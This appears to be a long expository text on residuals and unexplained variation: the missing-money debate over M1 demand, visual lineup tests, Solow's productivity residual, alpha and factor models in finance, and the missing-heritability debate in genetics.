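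The researchers tested each possible explanation by removing it from their equation. Over the ten quarters of missing money, the Chow statistic for the full equation was 0.67, which shows no break. Without the risk terms it rose to 2.78, enough to reject stability. Without gradual learning about new accounts it was 0.68, almost unchanged. They called the result "a smoking gun" and concluded that new financial instruments had not caused the shortfall of the 1970s, although new interest-paying checking accounts mattered in the 1980s.

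The risk variable could improve the fit just because it happens to dip in 1973 and peak in 1981, and so marks the periods when other equations failed. The researchers raised this possibility themselves, so they fitted a second version in which risk could act only by reducing the effective yield on bonds. It gave similar coefficients.

The equation also passed tests for correlated errors, changing variance and wrong functional form. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had used such tests to choose the equation. Later data were a better check. An earlier version used data up to 1985, and the equation remained stable when the researchers extended the data to the third quarter of 1988, though they had also revised their measure of risk.

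Boughton (1993), in *The Demand for M1 in the United States*, then found a rival equation for the same data that was also stable. It used more conventional variables, and he credited the improvement to the more flexible treatment of past values rather than to the variables for financial innovation. Hendry and Starr (1993), in *The Demand for M1 in the USA*, replied by combining the two equations. They found that their variables added a great deal to Boughton's equation, while his added little to theirs. But they had to explain how his equation could pass the stability tests if it left out important causes. They found that its errors contained an unstable part too small for the tests to detect, and acknowledged that such tests have fairly low power.

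The model of Baba and colleagues failed on later data. Hess, Jones and Porter (1998), in *The Predictive Failure of the Baba, Hendry and Starr Model of M1*, reproduced the original results but found that the model "completely breaks down over longer sample periods". They partly blamed the adjustment for learning, which had made money demand seem less sensitive to interest rates than it was, and also questioned the use of bond risk. They argued that varying the original assumptions would have exposed the weakness beforehand. The evidence that earlier models failed because they omitted bond risk looked strong in 1992 but is now doubtful.

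Some economists have since changed how they measure money instead of adding more causes to the model. In *Broad Divisia Money, Supply Pressures, and U.S. Inflation Following the COVID-19 Recession*, Bordo, Duca and Jones (2025) use a Divisia index, which weights each kind of deposit by how much it serves as money instead of simply adding them up. They find that they can model its relationship to consumer spending well in both the short and the long run. If they are right, part of the earlier problem was the definition of M1, which fully counts money in some accounts but excludes money in others.

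### Picking the real plot from a lineup

Formal tests check for patterns specified in advance. A person looking at a plot may notice others, but people also see patterns in pure noise. In 2009 Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed the lineup protocol, named after the police procedure, as a way to turn looking at a plot into a proper test.

The investigator simulates 19 sets of residuals from the fitted model and hides the plot of the real residuals among the simulated ones. Someone who has not seen the data then picks the plot that looks most different. If the model is correct, the chance of picking the real one is 1 in 20, or 5%, a threshold statisticians commonly use. More viewers make the test stronger. If five people choose independently, the chance that two or more pick the real plot by luck is about 2.3%.

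Weihao Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024 by showing people lineups in which the real residuals had a curve or a changing spread of known strength, and running formal tests such as RESET on the same data. The formal tests rejected the models much more often, including for departures too slight for viewers to pick out the plot. Li and colleagues therefore prefer lineups for checking a model, because with enough data a formal test will reject almost any model for faults too small to matter. A forecaster might disagree, because an error of 1% a quarter is hard to see in a plot but can add up. Goldfeld's static errors averaged less than 2% of M1 and still built up to nearly 10%.

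Lineups need many human viewers, so later in 2024 Li and another group of colleagues trained a computer-vision model to assess residual plots. It was trained on simulated plots to estimate how far the residuals' distribution is from the one a correct model would produce. In their simulations, it detected more departures than people did but fewer than the formal tests. It was slightly less effective with curves than with other faults.

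Its plots show residuals against fitted values, without dates. The two series of six residuals used above for the Durbin–Watson statistic contain the same numbers in a different order. Neither a person nor a computer could use such a plot to tell them apart unless the fitted values rose or fell steadily with time.

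## Productivity and stock returns: unexplained parts that were given names

In growth accounting and finance, economists named the unexplained part and measured it for its own sake, whereas economists who studied money demand treated forecast errors as a fault to remove. Growth economists call the output growth that labour and capital do not explain "total factor productivity", and often treat it as technological progress. Investors call the return that market risk does not explain "alpha", and often treat it as skill.

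The productivity residual and alpha are both averages that need not be zero, even though an ordinary least-squares fit with an intercept forces its residuals to average zero. The productivity residual can have a nonzero average because the growth calculation doesn't fit its baseline to the output figures, and alpha can be nonzero because it is the intercept itself.

### Solow's residual

In 1957 the American economist Robert Solow asked how much of his country's growth came from using more capital, such as buildings and machines. He started from a production function, a formula for the output Q that an economy gets from capital K and labour L:

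Q = A × F(K, L)

A represents everything that changes output while K and L stay the same. Over a short period, the growth of output is approximately

growth of Q = growth of A + s_K × growth of K + s_L × growth of L

The weight s_K is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%, and s_L is the same for labour. Nobody can observe these weights directly. But if firms compete, and pay for each input what one more unit of it adds to the value of output, the weights equal the shares of income that go to capital and labour, which are in the national accounts. Rearranging the equation gives the Solow residual:

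growth of A = growth of Q − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% with a weight of 0.3, and labour by 1% with a weight of 0.7. The residual is 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1%. If adjusting for workers' gains in skill raises measured labour growth to 1.5%, the residual falls to 3 − 1.2 − 1.05 = 0.75%, although output growth is the same.

Because the weights are calculated from incomes instead of fitted, they cannot absorb the effect of a missing variable and cause the usual omitted-variable bias. They can still be wrong. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, notes that the residual is biased if firms have enough market power to charge more than the cost of producing one more unit. In the first example, if the true weights were 0.4 and 0.6, the residual would be 0.8% instead of 1.1%.

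Solow found that American output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949. He attributed 12.5% of the increase to capital and the other 87.5% to "technical change", by which he meant any shift in the production function.

A year earlier, Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, reached a similar result over a longer period. Output per person roughly quadrupled between the 1870s and the years around 1950. Hours worked per person fell by 6% and capital per person tripled. He calculated that, combined, inputs per person rose by only 14%. Weighting the inputs by their values in the 1870s instead of the 1920s made the rise 44%, but productivity still accounted for most of the growth. Since economists knew little about what raises productivity, he called its large share "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

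That description is more accurate than "technical change". According to Hulten, the residual combines new techniques and better organisation, which economists want to measure, with the unwanted effects of measurement errors, omitted inputs and a wrong production function. It can also miss some of the contribution of technology. If a firm pays researchers to invent a better process, their work already counts as labour, so the residual includes only what the invention adds beyond its cost.

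### An attempt to make the residual disappear

In *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), Jorgenson and Griliches argued that nearly all of the residual was measurement error. They took American private output from 1945 to 1965 and corrected the figures one step at a time.

| Correction | Residual afterwards (% a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Combine different goods and inputs using weights that change each year | 1.49 |
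| Use better price indexes for buildings and equipment | 1.41 |
| Allow for how intensively people and machines worked | 0.96 |
| Weight each kind of capital by the cost of using it for a year, not its purchase price | 0.58 |
| Weight workers by the typical pay at their level of schooling | 0.10 |

The growth of inputs explained 52.4% of the growth of output at the start and 96.7% at the end. They concluded that people mostly have to pay to acquire knowledge, as with other kinds of capital, not that knowledge was unimportant.

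Edward Denison replied in 1969 in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*. He had put the contribution of productivity at 1.37 percentage points a year for 1950–62. Part of the disagreement came from the choice of dates. Starting in 1945, when the economy was still on a war footing, made the residual unusually small. Over Denison's period, the corrected figures left a residual of 0.30 instead of 0.10.

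The largest cause of the disagreement was the correction for how intensively firms used their capital. Jorgenson and Griliches had measured this by how much electricity factory motors consumed relative to their capacity. They applied the same trend to all other capital, including houses. But a factory running its motors for a second shift is little evidence that people are getting more service from their houses.

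Jorgenson and Griliches gave up most of this correction. Griliches (1988) recalls in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity* that the share of productivity growth they could explain then fell from 94% to 43%. Ramey (2021) writes in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* that the two sides had moved closer by 1972 but still disagreed about how to measure capital.

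Griliches still believed that economists should explain productivity growth instead of just measuring it, but he warned that a correction isn't right just because it shrinks the residual. In the 1970s, capital in many industries grew faster but output did not. The calculation attributed more of the growth to capital, so the residual shrank, even though output's poor performance had become harder to understand. He wanted separate evidence for each correction, for example from fitting production functions to data and testing whether schooling or research raised output by the assumed amount.

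### Idle factories and uncounted investment

The residual also moves with booms and recessions. Measured productivity fell by about 4% between 1974 and 1975, and Griliches pointed out that the American economy could hardly have lost 4% of its technology in a year. When sales fall, firms keep many of their workers and all of their machines, so recorded inputs drop less than the work done.

This was a serious problem for economists who took the residual as a direct measure of technology and argued that changes in technology cause business cycles. In *Sectoral Solow Residuals*, Burnside, Eichenbaum and Tavares Rebelo (1995) used industrial electricity consumption to measure capital services and found that this correction substantially changed the residual's behavior.

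Most businesses do not record how hard their employees work. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, estimated effort from the hours each employee works, because a firm that needs more from its existing staff tends to both lengthen their hours and press them to work harder. They also allowed for market power and for differences between industries. Their corrected measure of technology varied about half as much as the ordinary residual and reversed the apparent relation to the business cycle. The ordinary residual rises when firms use more labour and capital, but after an improvement in the corrected measure, hours and business investment fell at first and recovered only later.

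Another correction adds intangible capital, such as software, designs, brands and staff training. National accounts long treated most of this spending as a running cost, like electricity, although it adds to output for years. By one estimate, American statistics for 2003 still left out up to $800 billion of such investment. Including it raises measured output as well as capital, because the spending then counts as something the economy produced. On balance, capital becomes the main source of growth in output per hour, and the residual shrinks.

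Economists now use the residual to judge whether artificial intelligence has raised productivity. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. More capital per worker and more intensive use of inputs accounted for 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5%. The residual, which Li calls the contribution of better technology, was 0.7%, only slightly above its earlier rate of 0.5%.

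Over short periods, the correction for intensity can change the residual's sign. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, the ordinary residual grew by 1.1% in the year to mid-2026, while the corrected one fell by 0.42%. Technology is unlikely to have got worse that year. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used data up to the end of 2025 to estimate the probability that the economy had entered a period of fast growth. The estimate was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on the corrected residual. The same model gave similarly unclear results with data only up to 1997, although the computer boom was already under way.

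### Alpha

In finance, the baseline is a theory of what an investment ought to earn. William Sharpe, John Lintner and others developed the standard one, the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), in the 1960s. An investor who owns shares in many companies hardly notices when one of them has a bad year, but cannot escape a fall in the whole market. According to the model, investors should therefore earn a reward only for exposure to the market:

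return − safe rate = α + β × (market return − safe rate) + noise

The safe rate is what short-term government bills pay. Beta (β) measures exposure to the market. A portfolio with a β of 1.2 tends to rise or fall by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. If the model is right, alpha (α) is zero. Suppose the market beats bills by an average of 6% a year. A portfolio with a β of 1.2 should then beat them by 7.2%. If it beats them by 9.2%, its alpha is 2%.

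In 1968 Michael Jensen used alpha to judge the managers of 115 American mutual funds. Their average alpha was about −1.1% a year after expenses, so investors would have done better with a mix of bills and the market as a whole.

Alpha is hard to measure because stock returns are noisy. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 10% a year, then after 25 years the standard error of alpha is 10 ÷ √25 = 2%. The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is 1 for an alpha of 2%. Economists usually require a t-statistic of about 2, because when there is no real effect, it lands that far from zero only about 5% of the time. Reaching 2 with this portfolio would take a hundred years of data.

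### How patterns in alpha became factors

Researchers soon found groups of stocks whose alphas were not zero. In 1981 Rolf Banz showed that the stocks of small companies had earned higher returns than their betas could explain. Others found the same for value stocks, which have a high book-to-market ratio, meaning that the company's accounting value is large compared with the market value of its shares.

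Eugene Fama and Kenneth French brought the evidence together in 1992, using American stocks from 1963 to 1990. When they sorted companies into groups by book-to-market ratio, average returns rose from 0.30% a month in the lowest group to 1.83% in the highest. The groups had similar betas, so market exposure could not explain the difference.

The next year they turned these patterns into new variables. They formed one portfolio that buys small companies and sells large ones (SMB, for "small minus big"), and another that buys companies with a high book-to-market ratio and sells those with a low one (HML, "high minus low"). The returns on these portfolios are the factors in a larger model:

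return − safe rate = α + b × (market return − safe rate) + s × SMB + h × HML + noise

Fama and French tested their three-factor model on 25 stock portfolios sorted by size and book-to-market ratio. Most of the alphas, the average returns the model left unexplained, shrank close to zero, but the smallest companies with the lowest ratios still earned about 0.34% a month less than predicted.

This was a weaker success than it might seem, because Fama and French built the factors from the same two characteristics that had produced the alphas and then tested them on portfolios sorted by those characteristics. In 2010 Jonathan Lewellen, Stefan Nagel and Jay Shanken showed that in such portfolios almost any variable somewhat correlated with SMB and HML will appear to explain average returns. They recommended also testing other portfolios, such as stocks grouped by industry.

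The model also failed to explain momentum, the tendency of stocks that have risen over the past year to keep doing better than those that have fallen. Mark Carhart added a momentum factor in 1997. Fama and French added factors for profitability and investment in 2015, and found that these made HML redundant in their American data. By then other researchers had proposed hundreds of factors.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

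A reliable alpha could mean that investors have set the wrong price, or that the price is right and the baseline omits a risk for which investors demand a reward. Fama had pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test whether markets price stocks correctly without also assuming a model of the returns that correct prices would give. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem because a test can only reject correct pricing and the assumed model together.

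Value stocks are the standard example. Fama and French argued that companies with low share prices are often in difficulty and share a risk that the CAPM leaves out. In 1994 Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued instead that investors expect past growth to continue longer than it does, and so pay too much for fashionable companies and too little for dull ones. Adding HML to the model removes the alpha under either explanation, so the better fit is not evidence for one over the other.

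The market is also hard to measure, because in theory it includes everything people can invest in, even houses and their own education. Richard Roll argued in 1977 that nobody can observe that whole portfolio, so an alpha may show only that a stock index is a poor substitute for it.

In 2016, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff looked for evidence of the cause by following 97 variables that academic studies had reported as predicting stock returns. If a pattern was a reward for risk, publishing it should make little difference. If it was a pricing mistake, investors who read the study should trade on it and reduce the returns. If it was luck, the returns should fall as soon as the original data ended, even before publication.

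Returns were 26% lower in the period after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treated the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck, since some investors might have learned of the results early. They attributed the other 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had read the research. This suggests that a good part of the returns came from mispricing. But when Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 39 stock markets in 2020, they found a reliable fall after publication only in the United States.

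### Hundreds of tests on the same returns

A search through many candidate variables will turn up some that fit by chance. If researchers test 316 useless variables and accept those with t-statistics beyond about ±2, they should expect to accept about 16 (316 × 0.05). Since journals prefer positive results, readers may see those 16 and few of the 300 failures.

Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu catalogued 316 published factors in 2016 and asked how high the threshold for statistical significance should be. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest method, divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.016% for each factor, or a t-statistic of about 3.8. It keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but rejects many real effects. Other, less strict corrections limit the proportion of discoveries that are false. Harvey and colleagues recommended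 requiring a t-statistic above 3 for new factors. Of 296 factors that had passed the usual test, between 80 and 158 failed the stricter ones, depending on the correction.

These corrections depend on the number of tests run, which nobody knows because researchers rarely report the variables they tried and abandoned. The same problem affects any search for a missing variable among residuals, including attempts to explain the missing money.

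Two large attempts to repeat the published results then reached apparently opposite conclusions. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported in 2020 that only 35% of their variables had a t-statistic of at least 1.96. Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reported in 2023 that 82% of factors replicated.

| | Hou, Xue and Zhang | Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 452 variables, some repeated for different holding periods | 153 factors, each held for one month |
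| Weight of each stock | Its market value | Its market value, with a cap for the largest companies |
| Quantity tested | Average return | Alpha relative to the market |
| Variables that were not significant in the original study | Counted | Left out of the rate |
| Evidence for each factor | Its own returns | Its own returns and those of similar factors |

Hou and colleagues wanted to limit the influence of tiny companies, which make up about 60% of American stocks but only 3% of their total value. Many original studies gave every stock the same weight, so their results depended heavily on these companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. Weighting stocks by market value corrects that dependence but lets a few giant companies dominate a portfolio, so Jensen and colleagues capped their weight.

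Choosing between average return and alpha means choosing a baseline. A portfolio that tends to rise when the market falls can have a modest average return but a large alpha, because the CAPM predicts it will earn less than Treasury bills. When Jensen and colleagues tested average returns, as Hou and colleagues had, 56% of their factors replicated.

Jensen and colleagues also estimated the factors' alphas together instead of testing each factor alone. They sorted the factors into 13 themes, such as value and momentum, and used a Bayesian model that pulls each estimated alpha towards zero and towards the alphas of similar factors. This shrinks lucky results, but it also makes the estimates more precise, so a factor with moderate evidence of its own can pass if related factors did well. The method is reasonable if the related factors are a fair sample, but if researchers published mainly the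 lucky ones in each theme, the theme's average will be too high. Jensen and colleagues answered this concern partly with data from 93 countries, most of which the original studies had not used.

The lower replication rate is therefore more useful to an investor who wants to know whether a published strategy made money in large stocks, while the higher one is more relevant to whether the CAPM leaves out something real. Neither rate identifies what the CAPM might be missing. The 153 factors fall into 13 themes, so they represent far fewer than 153 separate causes.

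Factors with a plausible explanation do not seem to hold up much better in later data either. Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann searched 29,000 accounting ratios for t-statistics above 2, without using any theory. The ratios they found kept about half of their predictive power in later data, about the same as factors from peer-reviewed papers.

In 2025 Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov showed how easily such explanations can be written after the result is known. They searched more than 30,000 accounting signals and kept the 96 that passed a series of demanding tests. They then used language models to write three complete papers about each signal. The papers gave the signals invented names, and each of the three versions offered a different theoretical justification. Some of the citations were to studies that did not exist.

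## Missing heritability

Missing heritability is the difference between two estimates of how much of a trait's variance comes from genes. Researchers get the higher estimate by comparing relatives and the lower one by adding up the effects of DNA variants. Astronomers and economists instead subtracted a prediction from an observation. From 2008 onwards, geneticists disagreed about which estimate was wrong.

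### Estimating heritability from relatives

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance in a population that researchers attribute to genetic differences. A heritability of 80% for height means that they attribute 80% of the variance in height to genetic differences, not that genes produced 80% of anyone's height. Heritability also depends on the population. If every child had the same diet and schooling, less of the variance would come from the environment and heritability would rise. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive effects, in which each copy of a variant changes the trait by the same amount whatever other variants the person carries.

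The classical method compares identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Let A be the additive genetic share of the variance and C the share from the environment that twins have in common. Then

correlation of identical twins = A + C

correlation of fraternal twins = A/2 + C

Subtracting removes C, which leaves

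A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

If identical twins correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins at 0.3, the additive genetic share of variance (A) is 0.6 and the shared environmental share (C) is zero. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues reviewed fifty years of twin studies and found an average heritability of 49% across traits. For height the usual figure is about 80%. Pedigree studies use a wider range of relatives, such as siblings and cousins, and measure how quickly resemblance fades as relatedness falls.

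Geneticists treated these figures as an upper limit, because a formula that adds up the effects of DNA variants can explain at most the narrow-sense heritability. They expected such formulas to reach that limit eventually, as DNA data improved.

### Finding variants one at a time

In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers measure hundreds of thousands of SNPs, which are places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter, and test each one for a correlation with the trait. Because this amounts to about a million independent tests, they apply the Bonferroni correction and accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tries.

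Few variants pass so strict a test, because most explain very little. The share of variance that one variant explains is

2p(1 − p)β²

where p is the frequency of its less common version and β is the change in the trait per copy, in standard deviations. A variant with p = 0.5 and β = 0.02 explains 0.02% of the variance. Even with 150,000 people, a GWAS would have only an even chance of detecting it. A variant with a frequency of 0.1% would need an effect 16 times as large to explain as much.

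By 2008, studies of tens of thousands of people had found about 40 variants for height, which together explained about 5% of its variance. The journalist Brendan Maher called the puzzle "the case of the missing heritability" in *Nature* that year. Perhaps thousands of common variants had effects too small to detect, or the important variants were too rare for the standard tests to measure. The family studies might also have overestimated heritability.

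### Measuring variants that nobody has identified

In 2010 Jian Yang, Peter Visscher and colleagues found a way to measure the combined effect of all common SNPs without identifying any of them. Their method, now called GREML, uses people who are not close relatives. Pairs of such people still differ slightly in how much DNA they share. If common variants affect a trait, pairs who share slightly more DNA should be slightly more similar in that trait.

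1. For each SNP, count how many copies of the less common version each person carries (0, 1 or 2), and subtract the population average, 2p.
2. For each pair of people, multiply the two results, divide by the SNP's variance, and average over all M SNPs. With xᵢ and xₖ as the two people's counts, this gives their relatedness:

   relatedness = (1/M) × sum of (xᵢ − 2p)(xₖ − 2p) ÷ [2p(1 − p)]

3. Remove people until no pair has a relatedness above a low limit, such as 0.05. Siblings score about 0.5 and would bring their shared upbringing into the calculation.
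4. Assume that similarity in the trait rises in proportion to relatedness. If the trait has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected product of two people's values is their relatedness multiplied by the heritability.
5. Find the heritability that makes the observed similarities across all pairs most probable.

If heritability is 0.5, two people with a relatedness of 0.01 have standardized trait values whose expected product is only 0.005. That is too small to detect in one pair, but it can be detected across the roughly 61 billion pairs that 350,000 people form.

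Yang and colleagues estimated that common SNPs explain 45% of the variance in height, nine times as much as the variants found by 2008. According to a meeting summary from the US genome institute, NHGRI (2019), Visscher concluded from this that most of the heritability was not missing, but that the individual effects were too small to pass the significance test.

### A ladder of estimates

Each method counts more of the genetic variation than the one before, as the table shows for height. The figures for variants found by 2022 come from *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026), and the last two come from the sequencing study described below.

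| Estimate | What it includes | Share of variance in height |
|---|---|---|
| Variants found by 2008 | About 40 common variants | 5% |
| Variants found by 2022 | 12,111 common variants | 40% |
| All common SNPs (GREML, 2010) | Common variants, found or not | 45% |
| Whole-genome sequence | Common and rare variants | 71% |
| Pedigree | Additive resemblance between relatives | 88% |

In 2014 John Witte, Visscher and Naomi Wray gave the gaps separate names, calling the gap between the heritability explained by the variants found and that explained by all common SNPs "hiding heritability". This gap exists because samples are too small, so larger studies should close it. For height, a GWAS of more than 5 million people has almost done so.

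They called the gap between the heritability estimated from all common SNPs and the family estimate "still-missing heritability". It has several possible causes, which sequencing helps to separate. Whole-genome sequencing detects the rare variants that a standard GWAS does not measure, so any increase over the common-SNP estimate comes mainly from those variants. Any remaining gap between the sequencing estimate and the family estimate must come from variants the sequencing missed, non-additive effects, or an error in one of the estimates.

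### The 2025 sequencing study

A first attempt to estimate heritability from whole genomes was too small to give precise results. In *Assessing the contribution of rare variants to complex trait heritability*, Wainschtein, Jain and colleagues analysed 25,465 people and estimated a heritability of 0.68 for height and 0.30 for body mass index (BMI). Each estimate had a standard error of 0.10, so the true value for height could easily have been anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

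A much larger study, *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), appeared online in November 2025. It analysed the genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a medical research database. The researchers included 40 million variants with frequencies as low as one in 10,000, and sorted them into eight groups by frequency and by how strongly they correlate with their neighbours. They then used GREML to estimate a separate share of the variance for each group. For height, the standard error fell to 0.006.

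The family estimate came from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. A noisy measurement lowers both estimates, and in a forum discussion, *Relationship between missing heritability and measurement error*, one of the researchers explains that using the same cohort is the best way to avoid different amounts of error in the two.

Their usual pedigree model was

similarity of two relatives = r × A + r² × N

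where r is relatedness, A is the additive share and N represents effects that fade faster as relatedness falls, including interactions between genes and some shared environment. Suppose A is 0.4 and N is 0.2. Siblings, with r = 0.5, would then correlate at 0.25, and first cousins, with r = 0.125, at 0.053. Doubling the siblings' correlation would give a heritability of 0.5, which is too high, but comparing siblings with cousins allows the model to recover 0.4. It cannot remove an environmental influence that fades exactly in proportion to r, because that looks the same as A.

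On average across 34 traits, the sequence captured 88% of the pedigree heritability. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points and variants with a frequency below 1% for the other 20. The table shows how much the result varied.

| Trait | Sequence | Pedigree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.709 | 0.882 | 0.80 |
| BMI | 0.339 | 0.392 | 0.86 |
| Educational attainment | 0.347 | 0.409 | 0.85 |
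| Fluid intelligence | 0.328 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| White blood cell count | 0.324 | 0.319 | 1.02 |
| Number of children | 0.075 | 0.152 | 0.49 |
| Telomere length | 0.127 | 0.377 | 0.34 |
| Alanine aminotransferase (a liver enzyme) | 0.190 | 0.148 | 1.29 |

The additive effects captured by sequence data cannot exceed the total additive effects, so a sequence-to-pedigree ratio of 1.29 must come from error, mostly in the pedigree estimate. For 15 traits, Wainschtein and colleagues found no significant difference between the sequence and pedigree estimates, and suggested that the heritability of these traits is no longer missing. But pedigree estimates often have a standard error of about 0.03, so the comparison could miss a real gap of 0.06. For height, both estimates are precise, and the gap of 0.17 is far too large to be chance.

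GREML also measures heritability only as a total, without identifying which variants cause it. The team's own GWAS identified 12,129 associations between variants and traits, which on average accounted for 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of that from rare ones.

### Corrections for geography and marriage

GREML can count environmental differences as genetic through omitted-variable bias, for example when the model leaves out region. Some variants are more common in certain parts of Britain, and those regions also differ in schools and jobs. People from the same region therefore tend to be slightly more alike in both DNA and education, even if the shared variants have no effect on education.

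The researchers corrected for this in two ways. They calculated the main patterns of ancestry from the DNA, much as gene expression researchers estimate hidden variables from their data, and they grouped people by birthplace. The geneticist Alexander Gusev describes the effect of each correction in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*. Without corrections, the estimates for educational attainment and fluid intelligence were between 48% and 61%. Correcting for ancestry reduced them to 40–43%, and dividing birthplaces into as many as 100 groups reduced them to about a third. The estimate for height hardly changed. Nobody knows whether using 100 groups removes all of the bias, or whether it also removes some real genetic effects.

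Marriage patterns can also distort the estimates. Tall people tend to marry tall people, so a child who inherits height-raising variants from one parent is more likely to inherit them from the other too. Variants in different parts of the genome therefore become correlated, which affects estimators differently. Haseman–Elston regression, a simpler alternative to GREML, plots the product of each pair of people's trait values against their relatedness and takes the slope. Its estimate for height was 0.862, against GREML's 0.709, but fell to 0.702 after a correction for this assortative mating. For educational attainment, the correction reduced the estimate from 0.464 to 0.353, close to GREML's 0.347. Given this agreement, marriage patterns probably do not seriously distort the GREML figures.

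The study may overestimate the average contribution of rare variants, because the researchers selected the 34 traits from a list of 41 partly because rare variants had a detectable effect on them. The sample was too small to give results for people of other ancestries, and the reference genome they used lacks about 8% of human DNA.

### How both sides claimed the result

Many people expected the study to end the argument, but *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the two sides "can't agree which one" won. Writers who think that genes explain most differences between people pointed to the 88%. Their critics had always asked why nobody could find the missing genes, and these writers replied that sequencing had now found most of their effect. Gusev argued instead that the twin studies had overestimated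 heritability, so there had never been much more to find.

Both claims use the same sequence estimates. Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) emphasised in *The mystery of missing heritability* that the share of heritability explained is the contribution of measured variants divided by total heritability. The sequence estimates average 0.284, and the table divides this by three different totals. The first is the average of the study's own pedigree figures, and the other two are Gusev's averages.

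| Estimate of total heritability | Average | Share captured by the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigree model in the 2025 study | 0.33 | 85% |
| Simpler comparisons of relatives | 0.41–0.42 | 68–69% |
| Twin studies of similar traits | 0.5–0.6 | 47–57% |

The first share is 85% rather than 88% because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratios for each trait. The 2025 study could show that rare variants fill most of the gap between the heritability explained by common variants and its own pedigree estimates. It included no twin comparison, so it could not show directly why twin studies give higher figures.

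Some of the difference comes from measurement. The UK Biobank's test of fluid intelligence takes two minutes, and earlier research put its reliability at 0.61, which means 39% of the variance in scores is noise. Dividing the sequence estimate by the reliability raises it to about 55%, within the range twin studies report for IQ. The correction raises the pedigree estimate by the same proportion, so the sequence estimate remains the same share of the pedigree estimate.

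But a poor test cannot explain the whole pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten, the study's pedigree estimates average about 60% of typical twin estimates, and the shortfall is just as large for blood measurements, which laboratories make accurately.

### Estimates from within families

Researchers can avoid much of the confounding by using the randomness in how parents pass on DNA. Each child receives half of each parent's DNA, but chance decides which half. Full siblings therefore share 50% on average, but a particular pair usually shares between about 43% and 57%. Sibling regression tests whether pairs who share more DNA are also more alike. Social class and region cannot bias the comparison because the amount of DNA two siblings share does not depend on either.

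The method needs enormous samples to give a precise estimate. If heritability is 0.5, raising the shared DNA from 45% to 55% raises the expected correlation between siblings by only 0.05. The method also assumes that siblings do not influence each other in ways that depend on how much DNA they share, and its estimate can include some effects of interactions between genes.

Relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR) applies the same idea to people from different families. Two people may be slightly more or less related than their parents' DNA predicts. RDR uses only this deviation, much as an added-variable plot uses only the part of z that x cannot reproduce. This removes the effects of anything in the environment that follows the parents, including how they raise their children. RDR also largely leaves out interactions between genes, because most of its information comes from pairs in different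 families, who share few combinations of genes.

Gusev compares three studies that used different methods. In 2018, Alexander Young and colleagues applied RDR to 14 traits in Iceland. Loïc Yengo and colleagues applied sibling regression to 14 traits among customers of the testing company 23andMe. The third study is the sequencing study. The average heritability estimate in each is about 30%, roughly half the twin estimates for similar traits. Because the methods have different weaknesses, Gusev considers it unlikely that they are all wrong by the same amount.

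The three studies mostly examined different traits in different populations, so their results agree less closely than they appear to. For BMI, which many studies have measured, RDR and sequencing put heritability at 29–34%, sibling regression at 39–55%, and twin studies at 65–75%. Gusev suspects that interactions explain the gap between RDR and sibling regression, since sibling regression would include them and RDR would not.

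Educational attainment has the lowest within-family estimates. In the largest sibling regression, with about 80,000 pairs, the estimate was 7.6% with a standard error of 9.5%. This is consistent with values up to about 26%, which is below both the sequence estimate of 35% and the 40–50% that twin studies often report. The populations differ, but the result suggests that the sequence estimate still includes effects of family background.

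Yengo and colleagues published the final version of *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs* in October 2026. In the abstract, they stress that differences in DNA sharing within families are robust to most confounding. The psychologist Turkheimer (2026), in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, points out that the study leaves out education and cognitive ability, the two traits at the centre of the argument. The behavioural trait with the highest heritability was measured by a single question asking whether people prefer to talk or listen. Without that trait, half of the behavioural estimates would not be significant. Turkheimer concludes that the heritability of behaviour is real but about half of what twin studies indicated.

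### Interactions and phantom heritability

Twin estimates could be too high because genes interact. Suppose that additive effects account for 0.3 of the variance and interactions between pairs of genes for another 0.2. Identical twins share every combination of genes, so they correlate at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Fraternal twins have half the additive part in common but only a quarter of the interaction part, because each of them must inherit both variants in a pair. They correlate at 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. The twin formula gives

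2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6

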